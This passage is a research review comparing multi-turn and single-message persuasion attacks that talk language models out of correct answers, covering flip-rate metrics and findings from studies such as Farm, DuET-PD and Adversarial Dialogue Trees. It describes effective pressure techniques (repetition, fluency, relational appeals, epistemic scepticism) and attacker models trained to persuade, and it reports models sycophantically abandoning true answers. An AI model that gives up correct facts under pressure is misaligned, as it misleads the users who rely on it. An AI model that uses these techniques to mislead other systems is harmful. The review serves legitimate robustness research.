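# Multi-turn persuasion and single-prompt attacks on language models' factual and logical answers

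## What is being compared, and what counts as a changed answer?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model will often answer a factual question correctly and then give a wrong answer because the user disputed the right one. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) asked Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 1,000 trivia questions and replied to each answer with a short expression of doubt that contained no argument. The share of correct answers fell from 73.1% to 40.1%.

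Researchers who do offer arguments either put the whole case in one message or spread it over a conversation. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) observed in *The Earth is Flat because* that earlier work had mostly used a single turn, and built a test of persuasion over several turns on questions that the models could answer correctly. It is hard to tell whether a conversation misleads models more than a single message does, because the two usually differ in more than length.

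### One city and three attacks

Suppose a tester asks a model for the capital of Australia and the model answers Canberra. An attacker (a person, a script or another model) then tries to get this target model to answer Sydney instead. The attacker has four pieces of false evidence: a made-up encyclopedia entry, a made-up government notice, a quotation from an invented geographer, and a claim that everybody else agrees.

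The attacker could put all four pieces and the question into one long message and send it in a new conversation, which is a single-prompt attack. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker would send the pieces one at a time in the same conversation, and the target model would reply after each. The attacker could also open four new conversations and send one self-contained message in each. These are fresh attempts, because the target model has no access to the earlier ones.

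| Attack | Conversations | Attacker's messages in each | What the target model has in front of it at the last reply | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long message | 1 | 1 | The long message | 1 |
| Four-turn conversation | 1 | 4 | All four messages and its own three earlier replies | 1 |
| Four fresh attempts | 4 | 1 | One message | 4 |

The four-turn conversation and the four fresh attempts use the same number of messages, but the conversation is one try with four turns, while the fresh attempts are four tries with one turn each. Extra tries can raise the score by themselves if the tester counts the attack as successful when any one of them works, a rule known as best-of-k. Suppose a message has a 30% chance of producing "Sydney" each time it is sent. Four independent attempts then produce at least one "Sydney" with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, even though the message and the model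 are unchanged. How much the extra tries add depends on where the 30% comes from. If the model always gives way on three questions in ten and never on the other seven, four attempts score 30%, the same as one.

Published figures mix up multi-turn conversations and repeated single-message attempts. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (Cai, 2026) reports success "over 8 turns" against DeepSeek-Chat, with a top score of 96% on 50 factual questions. Each turn is a new conversation, and a question counts as a success if any of up to eight attempts draws out the chosen false answer. The 96% is therefore a best-of-8 score for single messages and doesn't measure success in an eight-turn conversation. A well-known figure from early work on persuasive prompts also allows repeated attempts. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues,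 2024) reports harmful output from three models of that time in over 92% of cases within ten trials.

A conversation can also contain hidden tries. If the tester records an answer after each of the four turns and counts "Sydney" at any turn as a success, the attacker has had four chances. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks on safety rules, treats extra turns, retries and sampled strategies as search, because each gives the attacker another opportunity to recover from a refusal or abandon an approach that isn't working. A gap between two published success rates may come only from a difference in the amount of search, so a fair comparison has to allow the same amount for both attacks.

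An attacker can also learn from failure without holding a conversation. In the fuller versions of Cai's method, the attacker records every failed attempt, works out why the target model resisted, and rewrites the next message accordingly. The target model sees each new message with no record of the earlier attempts.

### How a conversation reaches the model

In the standard arrangement, a chat model doesn't remember earlier messages, so the program around it keeps the transcript and sends all of it again whenever the user adds a line. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, calls the interface "stateless" by default for this reason, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same practice for its own models. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their side so that the programmer doesn't have to resend it. The model still processes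 the earlier text, and OpenAI bills the earlier input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as input again at each turn.

Cai puts the difference between a conversation and a fresh attempt into two short formulas. Write p for the attacker's message at step t, r for the reply, M for the target model and H for the history up to that point. In a conversation,

r_t = M([H_{t−1}, p_t]),

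and in a fresh attempt,

r_t = M(p_t).

By the fourth message about Australia, then, the target model's input includes all the attacker's messages and the model's own replies, which serve as a kind of evidence. If the model has answered Canberra three times, it may be more likely to do so a fourth time, and Cai argues that refusals perpetuate themselves in this way. But if the model has conceded that "sources differ", it may equally become more likely to answer Sydney. We can't tell from the mechanism alone which effect is larger.

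Because the conversation history is only text, an experimenter can edit it. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replay a question, an answer and one line of pushback to eleven recent models and ask for the answer again, about 760,000 times in all. The answer in the transcript is usually the model's own, but in some runs they plant one. This method lets them change a single element and leave the rest of the text exactly as it was.

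One common design falls between the attacks in the table. The model answers, the user objects once, and the model answers again. There is only one attacking message, but the target model's input already contains its own correct answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used this design in their doubt test on Llama. The test is a short conversation, and its results do not show what effect the same objection would have in a message on its own.

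### False answers and forbidden answers

A persuasion attack uses argument, false evidence or social pressure to try to get a false answer from a model, such as "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. No safety rule forbids that answer, so the obstacle is what the model has learned about Australia. A jailbreak tries to get output that the model's safety rules forbid, such as instructions for making a weapon, which may be perfectly accurate. The obstacle in that case is the model's training to refuse.

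The two studies also measure success differently. Cai's program compares the target model's answer with the chosen false answer and excludes replies that mention the false answer only to deny it. Zeng and colleagues needed to judge harm, so they had GPT-4 rate each reply from one to five and counted only fives as successes.

The methods still overlap considerably. A technique such as citing an expert can be used to support either a false claim or a dangerous request. An attacker can cite the nonexistent geographer in support of Sydney, or an equally fictitious laboratory director in support of a dangerous request. Zeng and colleagues compiled 40 such techniques from psychology, marketing and other social sciences and used them for jailbreaks. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) used six of them (appeals to evidence, logic, experts, authorities, and positive and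 negative emotion) to talk models out of correct answers to exam questions. Cai also adapted the list for false facts.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which classifies jailbreaks to help detect them, treats persuasion as one of several families of techniques. It attributes persuasion's effect to patterns of social influence that models learn from the human dialogue in their training text. That explanation is plausible, and it would apply to false answers as much as to forbidden ones. It doesn't imply that all models respond alike, and *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) found that different models gave way to different principles of persuasion.

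Some tests fall on the border between changed answers and jailbreaks. Tan and colleagues also used multiple-choice safety questions with one safe option. A model that switches to an unsafe option is wrong according to the answer key, but it has only picked a letter. A jailbreak result is at best indirect evidence of how a model would answer a question about capital cities, even if the attack is worded similarly.

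### Counting the changes

Two measures dominate this literature. The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that are wrong after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of all attacked items on which the attacker reaches a stated goal. The two can differ widely. If a model first answers seven of ten questions correctly and all ten are attacked, the flip rate is a share of the seven, while the attack success rate is a share of the ten.

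| Capital of | First answer | Attacker's goal | Answer after the attack | Flip? | Goal reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | yes | yes |
| Canada | Ottawa | Toronto | Toronto | yes | yes |
| Turkey | Ankara | Istanbul | Istanbul | yes | yes |
| New Zealand | Wellington | Auckland | Christchurch | yes | no |
| Brazil | Brasília | Rio de Janeiro | Brasília | no | no |
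| Morocco | Rabat | Casablanca | Rabat | no | no |
| Vietnam | Hanoi | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi | no | no |
| Kazakhstan | Almaty (wrong) | Shymkent | Shymkent | not eligible | yes |
| Nigeria | Lagos (wrong) | Kano | Kano | not eligible | yes |
| Myanmar | Yangon (wrong) | Mandalay | Naypyidaw (right) | not eligible | no |

Four of the seven correct answers flipped, so the flip rate is 4/7, or 57%. The attacker reached the goal on five of the ten questions, so the attack success rate is 50%. New Zealand counts towards the flip rate only, because the model abandoned the right answer without adopting the attacker's. Kazakhstan and Nigeria count towards the attack success rate only, because the model's first answers were already wrong. If the tester had excluded the three questions that the model got wrong at the start, the same behaviour would have given an attack success rate of 3/7, or 43%.

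A third way to report the result is to give accuracy before and after the attack, which readers easily mistake for a flip rate. Tan and colleagues found that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on hard exam questions fell from 55.85% to 27.32% after three turns of misleading persuasion. The model abandoned 51.08% of its correct answers (55.85 × (1 − 0.5108) = 27.32), not the nearly three quarters that a reader might infer from the final score. The calculation is exact because Tan and colleagues applied misleading persuasion only where the first answer was right. If a test also puts pressure on wrong answers, some of them become right, as with Myanmar, and the fall in accuracy understates how many right answers flipped. The drop from 73.1% to 40.1% in the trivia test therefore implies a flip rate of at least 45%, and a higher one if the doubt corrected any mistakes.

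*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) measures these changes separately. It defines the flip rate as the probability of a wrong second answer given a correct first one. After a single objection, the rate was 41.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 43.1% for Llama-3.2-1B. The same objections turned a wrong first answer into a right one in only 12.5% and 14.0% of cases. Both models are very small by present standards, so the paper's categories are more useful than its rates. They include one that the table above omits, for replies that withdraw the first answer without giving another. Llama did this in 8.2% of cases and Qwen in 1.4%. Counting these replies as flips widens the gap between the models from about one percentage point to eight.

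A grading method can misjudge whether an answer has changed. If the question is about Australia's capital, a program that searches the reply for the word "Canberra" will mark "you're right, it isn't Canberra, it's Sydney" as correct. When Aamir and Bin Adil replaced such a search with a language model that judged the final answer, the measured rate at which models gave way rose by about 18 points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

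Some answers would have changed without any pressure, because models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same request differently the second time. Huang and Zhang measure this by deleting the user's objection and replaying everything else, then subtract the result from the rate with the objection in place. Without any objection, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answers as much as 26% of the time in part of their arithmetic test. With an ordinary flip rate, all of those changes would have been attributed to the attacker. A flip also doesn't show whether the model presented Sydney as true or merely went along with what the user asked for. That is a question about sincerity and needs separate tests.

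### What "belief" means in this work

Papers on persuasion often call the answer a model gives its "belief". *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines belief operationally, as what a model states in reply to a question and which action it chooses when it has tools. A belief shifts when either of these changes after text has built up in the input. For statements, the shift is written p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c), where p is the probability of reply y to question x, first without added context and then with context c. For actions, suppose a travel assistant would normally book a flight to Canberra for a customer who asks to go to Australia's capital. If it books Sydney once context has built up, its belief has changed in this sense, whatever it writes in the chat.

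Confidence would be a less reliable measure. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that, for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3-70B, answers that stayed the same through every turn of persuasion had started with higher confidence scores than those that eventually changed. For Qwen 2.5-7B, the unchanged answers had started lower, at 2.85, compared with between 3.59 and 4.01 for the others.

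Philosophers dispute whether any of this amounts to belief in the full sense. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues briefly that it can, because models know a great deal about the world and to know something is to believe it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets a stricter standard, with four criteria that an internal state of the model would have to meet, and allows that perhaps no such state exists. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks only whether talk of beliefs helps to predict what a model does. It finds that such talk helps for highly capable models and less so for early ones, and grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Comparing one message with several turns doesn't require settling this dispute, because it only requires agreement about which answers are wrong, and the sceptic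 would also mark "Sydney" wrong.

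## Can several turns of argument move a model off an answer it had right?

Yes, every model in the four main studies gave up some correct answers after several turns of argument. On questions of fact, models from 2023 and 2024 gave up between about one in six and nearly all of their correct answers over three or four turns, depending on the model and the questions. The one study that includes models from 2026 shows that they can still be argued out of correct answers, but it does not show how often this happens.

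### The test that the others build on

In 2023, Xu and colleagues introduced an approach that later studies followed. They built a dataset called Farm, short for "fact to misinform", from 500 questions in each of three public collections: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), Natural Questions (short factual answers) and TruthfulQA (longer answers). GPT-4 could answer all 1,500. The researchers made the questions multiple-choice and added a "don't know" option to each.

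For each question, the researchers chose a false answer and had GPT-4 write one plain assertion of it and nine longer messages arguing for it. Three of the longer messages appealed to logic and evidence, three to the speaker's credentials and three to emotion. For the question of whom a whale swallows in the Bible, the right answer is Jonah and the false one is Noah, and one of the logical messages relies on an invented finding about fossil whales. The Natural Questions items appear twice, once with a claim that only denies the right answer and once with a claim that gives a different one. The researchers removed 48 failed items, which left 1,952.

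The tester asks the target model the question and continues only if the answer is right. The attacker then asserts the false answer and follows up with up to three messages, all of the same type. After each turn, the tester asks the original question again and leaves this exchange out of the transcript so that it can't influence later turns. The conversation ends when the model picks a wrong option, or after four turns.

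The tester repeats the question because a model's replies to the attacker didn't reliably match the answer it would choose. In roughly a quarter to nearly half of ChatGPT's conversations, depending on the question set, the model agreed with the false claim in a reply but still picked the right option when the tester asked. Xu and colleagues use the word "sycophancy" only for this behaviour. The attacker's messages are still in the conversation when the tester asks, so the check doesn't show what the model would answer in a new one.

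Farm counts an answer as lost only if the model moves to a wrong option, so a model that switches from "yes" to the "don't know" option counts as having resisted. ChatGPT switched to "don't know" at least once in 44.3% of its conversations about BoolQ questions.

### How many correct answers change

After up to four turns of argument, GPT-4 had switched to a wrong option on 20.7% of the Farm questions it had first answered correctly. The figure was 47.9% for Vicuna-13B, an open model, 50.1% for ChatGPT, 63.7% for the smaller Vicuna-7B and 78.2% for Meta's Llama-2-7B. Models that started with higher accuracy tended to lose a smaller share of their correct answers, though the pattern is rough. ChatGPT started at 72.2% and Vicuna-13B at 61.0%, yet Vicuna-13B lost a slightly smaller share.

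Tan and colleagues used harder questions in 2025. Their test, DuET-PD, takes 1,300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam-style problems in subjects such as law and health, and 946 from SALAD-Bench, which covers safety. GPT-4o-mini chose the most plausible wrong option for each question and wrote most of the messages in its favour. Over three turns, every message asserts the wrong option. Six of the seven versions also add one type of appeal, such as to evidence or to an expert, and the seventh only repeats the assertion.

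If the model's first answer is wrong, the test instead has a user argue for the right one, using the same seven methods as the attacker. The results below are for MMLU-Pro after three turns, averaged over all seven methods.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers lost to false persuasion | Wrong answers put right by true persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.85% | 51.08% | 85.32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.08% | 71.28% | 96.41% |
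| Gemma-2-9B | 41.54% | 85.77% | 95.19% |
| Qwen2-7B | 40.00% | 67.75% | 84.95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.69% | 89.70% | 97.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.38% | 96.65% | 98.74% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.46% | 95.18% | 98.34% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 31.54% | 83.07% | 94.51% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 24.15% | 73.34% | 88.00% |

In Tan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o kept about 49% of the answers it initially had right. They write that it "retains its correct stance in only 27.32% of cases", but that figure is its final accuracy over all the questions.

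Llama-3.1-8B switched to the user's answer in nearly every case, whether the user was right or wrong. That is hard to call persuasion. GPT-4o was more selective, giving up 51% of its right answers and correcting 85% of its wrong ones. Part of that gap may have nothing to do with the quality of the arguments, however, because the two percentages cover different questions, those the model knew and those it didn't. If the model was less sure of its wrong answers, it would give them up more easily whatever the user wrote.

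The newer version of each small model was also easier to persuade. The flip rate rose from 67.75% for Qwen2 to 89.70% for Qwen2.5, with smaller rises for Mistral and Llama. Tan and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards agreement with the user, which would fit these results, but they didn't test it. The nine models lost an average of 52.15% of their correct answers on the safety questions and 79.31% on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o lost only 12.47% on the safety questions.

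Some of the same models appear in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, which in its latest version covers six. The researchers rebuilt the Farm procedure with new messages written by GPT-4o. They kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. This left 420 from BoolQ and 368 from PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical research. (A further set asks whether online posts express hatred, which is less clearly a matter of fact.) After each turn a separate prompt asks for a bare yes or no. The study reports the share of answers that held, and subtracting this from 100 gives the share that changed. Placed beside the MMLU-Pro results of Tan and colleagues, the rates look like this:

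| Model | MMLU-Pro, three turns | BoolQ, up to four turns | PubMedQA, up to four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 16.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% | 42.1% | 71.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 83.1% | 91.1% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | not tested | 39.3% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | not tested | 54.7% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | not tested | 95.7% | 98.5% |

GPT-4o-mini gave up 16% of its correct answers in one test and 71% in another. The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of this difference. The model initially got only 43% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, whereas the BoolQ set included only questions that a stronger model answered with near-certainty. But difficulty can't explain all of it, because Mistral kept more of its answers on the hard exam questions than on the easy yes-or-no ones. Mistral was also steadier than Qwen2.5-7B in the first column but far less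 steady in the other two. A flip rate therefore depends on both the model and the test, and a ranking of models from one of these studies may not hold in another.

Larger models also don't always do better. Qwen2.5-72B, which has about ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as Qwen2.5-7B, did slightly better on BoolQ but worse on the medical questions.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* prints a scoring formula that divides the number of changed answers by the number of all questions, not just those the model first got right. By that formula, Llama-3.2-3B could reach 98.5% only if it had answered at least 98.5% of the medical questions correctly before the attack. That would be remarkable for so small a model, so the researchers probably divided by the number of initially correct answers, as Xu and colleagues do.

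### Does the quality of the argument matter?

In Farm, several turns of argument seemed to move models off correct answers. Xu and colleagues tested five models on four question sets. Logical messages misled the model most often in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and appeals to credentials did so in the other five. GPT-4 was almost immune to bare repetition.

Tan and colleagues found that repeating a false answer can change a model's answer without any argument. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, repeating the false answer three times without giving a reason produced a flip rate of 32.21%, averaged over knowledge and safety questions. Invented evidence raised this by less than nine points, to 40.93%. For the seven smaller open models, repetition alone produced a rate of 76.02%. No appeal did better, and emotional appeals did clearly worse, at about 66%.

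Repetition may have been weak in Farm and strong in DuET-PD because the wording differed. The repeated message in Farm presents the false claim as the user's belief, while in DuET-PD the user states it as the correct answer. A model that takes the DuET-PD message as a correction has some reason to accept it. Neither study varied this wording while holding the rest fixed, so this explanation is a guess.

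*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* tested six variations of the basic attack, each with one change. Two changed the source, using a note that presented the speaker as either a member of the model's own group or someone with authority over it. Two changed the message, making it more polite or adding statistics. The last two changed the receiver, using a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation) to assign the target model a trait such as low self-esteem.

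No change worked on all models. On the BoolQ questions, the note about authority raised the flip rate of Llama-3.3-70B from 54.7% to 68.4% but lowered Mistral's from 91.1% to 72.6%. Politeness made GPT-4o-mini slightly easier to mislead but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's flip rate from 95.7% to 76.5%. The prompt about low self-esteem more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's rate, from 16.0% to 35.5%. That last result is weak evidence of what an ordinary user could do, because whoever deploys the model normally writes the system prompt.

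Combining the most effective change of each kind didn't reliably help the attacker either. GPT-4o-mini's rate on BoolQ rose to 50.6%, but Mistral's was 88.9% with one of the changes alone and only 51.9% with the combination. An attacker who combines persuasive devices may therefore do worse than one who uses a single device, and can't know in advance whether that will happen.

The format in which a model must answer can also change its flip rate by more than most of the persuasive devices do. When models had to give a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer, their average resistance fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. The researchers had expected it to rise, because people who state their confidence tend to hold their views more firmly. GPT-4o-mini kept 18.7 percentage points fewer of its answers on average, though Mistral kept 36.3 points more on BoolQ under the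 basic attack. The attacker's messages were the same with and without the confidence scores.

### Resistance and stubbornness

Training a model to resist false claims can also make it reject true corrections. Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of replies to favour the better one. When all the training conversations rewarded resistance to false claims, the flip rate on MMLU-Pro (the share of correct answers the model gave up for false ones) fell from 96.65% to 6.57%, but the share of true corrections it accepted also fell, from 98.74% to 14.35%. When the researchers mixed in conversations in which the user was right, the model accepted 89.44% of true corrections, but the flip rate rose to 73.54%. A system prompt that urged caution made almost no difference on these questions, with a flip rate of 94.77%.

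*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* reports a more encouraging result for one model, GPT-4o-mini. For each model, the researchers collected questions on which it had given way under at least some conditions, and trained it to resist persuasion on 400 of them. On 100 others from the same set, GPT-4o-mini held 98.6% of its correct answers, up from 60.1% before training. An instruction to keep to correct answers, without any training, did nearly as well (95.0%). Training made almost no difference to Llama-3.3-70B (13.1% before and 13.7% after), but the instruction raised its figure to 39.2%. The researchers checked that the trained models still knew the answers, but not whether they would accept a correction from a user who was right. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-4o-mini learned to judge arguments better or to disregard them.

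### Truths that ought to be hard to shake

Most people could be argued out of an answer about medical research, but it would be more surprising if they were argued out of 2 + 2 = 4. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether language models hold on to such elementary truths by trying to get them to accept that 2 + 2 = 5, that the Earth is flat, that evolution is false, that the Apollo Moon landing was faked and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain.

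The idea of a core belief comes from philosophy and psychology, where a belief is central if a person who gave it up would have to revise many others. All counting and measurement presupposes that 2 + 2 = 4, whereas far less depends on the status of Madrid, which Sokol and colleagues include as the most peripheral of the five. They expect a central belief to survive an objection that its holder can't answer. For example, people who can't rebut a sceptic's argument against arithmetic usually still believe that 2 + 2 = 4.

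Their method, which they call Adversarial Dialogue Trees, uses no false evidence about the Earth or Spain. It applies four kinds of pressure:

- **Epistemic:** the attacker argues that the model has no knowledge of its own, only patterns from training data that it can't check.
- **Relational:** the attacker appeals to friendship or partnership and treats agreement as a sign of trust.
- **Concession exploitation:** the attacker takes something that the model admitted earlier and demands that it apply the admission to the truth in question.
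- **Meta-argumentative:** the attacker criticises the way the model argues, for example its habit of conceding a point and then carrying on as before.

Sokol and colleagues ran the full 20-turn sequence five times for each model and statement, each time in a new conversation. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In February 2026 they repeated the work with eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and a newer DeepSeek Reasoner.

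All eight of the earlier models gave up their correct answers, typically within three to eight turns, and relational pressure was enough to cause this. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted Barcelona as the capital after the attacker had established that friends trust each other. Some of the later models were much harder to persuade this way. They pointed out the contradiction the attacker was trying to create, rejected the premise behind it, and would refuse to continue rather than give up the fact.

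General scepticism still worked on these models. They first conceded that their confidence reflects the statistics of their training data. They then accepted that they couldn't verify their own reasoning without relying on it, and finally that they were in no position to reject any particular claim, including the false one. When this failed, the attacker criticised the model's style of argument, and Sokol and colleagues report that the remaining models then gave in too.

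The result is weaker than it sounds, mainly because failure is defined broadly. A model fails if, in even one of five runs, it endorses the false statement or explicitly suspends judgment about the true one. The published results don't separate these two outcomes or report how often they occurred. A model that once withheld judgment on whether 2 + 2 = 4, at the end of a long exchange about the limits of knowledge, therefore gets the same mark as a model that declared the Earth flat in all five runs. The Farm score, by contrast, counts a retreat to "don't know" as resistance.

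The coding also relies on what the model writes to the attacker. Sokol and colleagues excluded replies that were openly hypothetical, and their prompts told the model not to merely entertain the claim. They acknowledge that a model might still be playing along without saying so. In one of their examples, GPT-4o calls it "reasonable" to accept the claim about the Moon landing but never states that the landing was fake. Asking the model a separate question after each turn would have helped, because in the Farm conversations ChatGPT often agreed with the attacker and then picked the right option anyway.

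Sokol and colleagues describe their procedure in two inconsistent ways. According to the methods section, they stopped a run as soon as the model gave way and chose later challenges based on its replies, but according to the caption to the main results, every model went through all 20 of the same challenges regardless of its answers. If the challenges did depend on the replies, the number of turns a model lasted can't be compared directly across models, as the researchers themselves point out.

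The study shows that a patient attacker could get a model to abandon each of these truths. It also gives good reason to think that resistance to social pressure has improved. That improvement may have taken longer than the four months between the two test dates, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the two groups of models are further apart in age than the tests are.

### Where the evidence on newer models stops

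The newest models in any of the four studies are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and the others from February 2026, and the only results for them are the marks just described. All the flip rates come from older models. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* lists the absence of the largest commercial models among its limitations.

Developers have worked on the problem. According to Sokol and colleagues, OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and Anthropic describes multi-turn sycophancy evaluations for its Claude 4.5 models. They also cite an account of synthetic training data meant to reduce sycophancy when users push back on Claude Opus 4.7, which was released too late for them to test. This work could explain why appeals to friendship had little effect on the later models. Sokol and colleagues do not claim that it does, because they tested finished products and could not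 separate the effects of training from those of system instructions.

They also suggest how to test whether such training generalizes. A model that has only learned to resist familiar kinds of pressure should still fail when the attacker invents a new kind, changes the order or disputes a fact the model wasn't trained to defend. A developer's evaluation would have to include such cases. It would also have to report factual answers separately, because sycophancy in the broad sense includes flattery and agreement with opinions, and a model could improve on those without getting better at keeping its correct factual answers.

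### The missing single message

None of the four studies tested whether the same material would have worked as well in a single message. Xu and colleagues come closest, reporting that "repetition is more effective than single-turn". When the attacker only repeated the false claim, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had given up between 1.42 and 2 times as many correct answers by the fourth turn as by the first. But the "single turn" here is the first turn of the same conversation, when the model has read only one short assertion. By the fourth turn it has read four. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether four assertions in one message would have had the same effect.

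The count of wrong answers also could not fall from one turn to the next, because a question left the test as soon as the model picked a wrong option. The models' answers were slightly random, so some of the increase would have appeared even if the later messages had been blank.

The first turn in Farm only asserts the wrong answer, and the arguments start in the second. Any rise in changed answers between the first turn and the fourth therefore mixes the effect of more turns with the effect of adding arguments. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* adopts the same design. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by including an appeal from the first message, but all their attacks last three turns, so the only shorter comparison is their own first turn.

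It is unclear how much of the conversation some of the models saw. According to an appendix to *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, the researchers did not append the models' responses to the messages, to keep them from influencing later rounds. This may refer only to the yes-or-no checks. If it also covers the replies to the attacker, the target model saw all the attacker's messages so far with none of its own answers in between, which is closer to one long message than to a dialogue.

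The Adversarial Dialogue Trees offer the best reason to expect that a conversation matters, because an attacker can exploit a concession only after the model has made one. But the kind of pressure also changes from turn to turn. When Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the early challenges and gave way to later ones, the later ones may have succeeded because of what came before them or because they were better arguments. Sokol and colleagues did not vary the order of the challenges or start a new conversation with the argument that had worked.

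## How much can one message do on its own?

A single message can change a model's answer. In the first experiment below, attackers with no special training or advice got three small open models to give a chosen false answer in about 29% to 68% of cases. An attacker trained by trial and error has succeeded more than 90% of the time against the model it practised on. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave the false answer much less often.

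### A fact and its false replacement

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, write a fact as a triple (s, r, o), made up of a subject, a relation and an object. For the capital of Australia, s is Australia, r is "capital" and o is Canberra. The attacker wants the target model to replace o with a false object o\*, such as Sydney. If M_p is the attacker and M_r the target model, the attacker's score is

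P(M_p) = E[ 1( M_r( M_p(s, r, o\*), s, r ) = o\* ) ].

In the formula, the attacker writes a message arguing for Sydney, and the target model answers the question after receiving it. The function 1(…) equals one if the answer is Sydney and zero otherwise, and E averages over all the facts. The target model's resistance is 1 − P. The formula includes only one message, although the paper calls the exchanges "adversarial dialogues".

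This is an attack success rate, not a flip rate, because the average covers every fact, including those the target model didn't know. The facts come from CounterFact, a public collection that includes some obscure facts, such as the city where the German writer Eugen Roth worked. If a small model never learned about Roth, accepting a confidently worded paragraph that places him in Paris doesn't change a correct answer. Cai took the 50 questions for the best-of-8 test from the same collection.

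Ju and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on 1,919 facts. They first had each model try to persuade every other model, and itself, without advice on how to persuade. The best attacker's average success rate barely reached 50%. They then told each attacker to use one of eleven strategies from psychology, with each model as both attacker and target. The table gives the success rates for six of these strategies. The GPT-4o column averages its rates on four topics, weighted by the number of facts in each.

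| Strategy given to the attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 44.4% | 68.1% | 19% |
| Fluency | 40.8% | 53.2% | 76.1% | 30% |
| Scarcity | 41.6% | 46.1% | 69.3% | 23% |
| Repetition | 26.0% | 55.3% | 73.1% | 23% |
| Authority | 32.9% | 42.1% | 61.5% | 20% |
| Argument quality | 31.5% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 17% |
| Flattery | 20.8% | 34.1% | 65.5% | 7% |

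The fluency strategy is named after people's tendency to trust statements that are easy to read. It raised the success rate by at least eight points on all four models. Telling the attacker to improve the quality of its arguments lowered the rate on three of them, and flattery lowered it on all four. Each model was persuading itself, so a high success rate can mean a skilled attacker, a weak target or both. The effect of a strategy is easier to interpret because the attacker and target stay the same within each column.

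The Farm test left open whether repeating a false claim works only over several turns. In the repetition row, the claim is repeated within one message. This raised success by eleven points on Qwen and by about four or five on Falcon and GPT-4o, but lowered it by three on Llama. Repetition can therefore work without a multi-turn conversation, at least on some models.

When Ju and colleagues reworded the question, the success rate fell for all the models, so some of the changed answers depended on the original wording. A model that treated Paris as the answer should give it however the question is worded, so a score based on one wording probably overstates how much the message changed the model's view of the fact.

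### Choosing among strategies

No strategy was best for every model, and the best one often differed by topic, so Ju and colleagues tried to train the three open models to choose a strategy themselves. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make it more likely to write the preferred text in each pair. For each of 3,000 further facts, the attacker wrote messages using different strategies, and the researchers paired messages that had worked with messages that had failed. They dropped any fact on which every strategy worked or none did.

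This training added very little. Without a prescribed strategy, the attacker's success rate rose from 29.0% to 30.2% on Llama and from 68.1% to 69.6% on Falcon, and fell from 44.4% to 40.8% on Qwen. The best result with any prescribed strategy rose by about two points on Llama and by less than one on the other two. After training, the attackers still did between 7 and 15 points worse without a prescribed strategy than with the best one.

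The paper nevertheless concludes that the attackers learned to select good strategies. The strongest support is that some poor strategies improved a great deal, such as flattery on Llama, which rose from 20.8% to 33.5%. But this shows that the attacker got better at writing persuasive messages under a bad instruction, not that it learned to choose a good strategy. GPT-4o classified 71% of Llama's messages before training, and 67% afterwards, as relying on argument quality, even though fluency and scarcity both worked better.

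Attackers may have had little to gain from choosing a strategy by topic in any case. The paper divides the facts into four groups, covering people, geography, culture and everyday life. Based on the untrained attackers' results and the size of each group, using the best strategy for each group would have raised the success rate by less than one percentage point over always using the best single strategy. The best strategy could still vary from fact to fact within a group, which the group averages would hide.

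### Learning by trial and error
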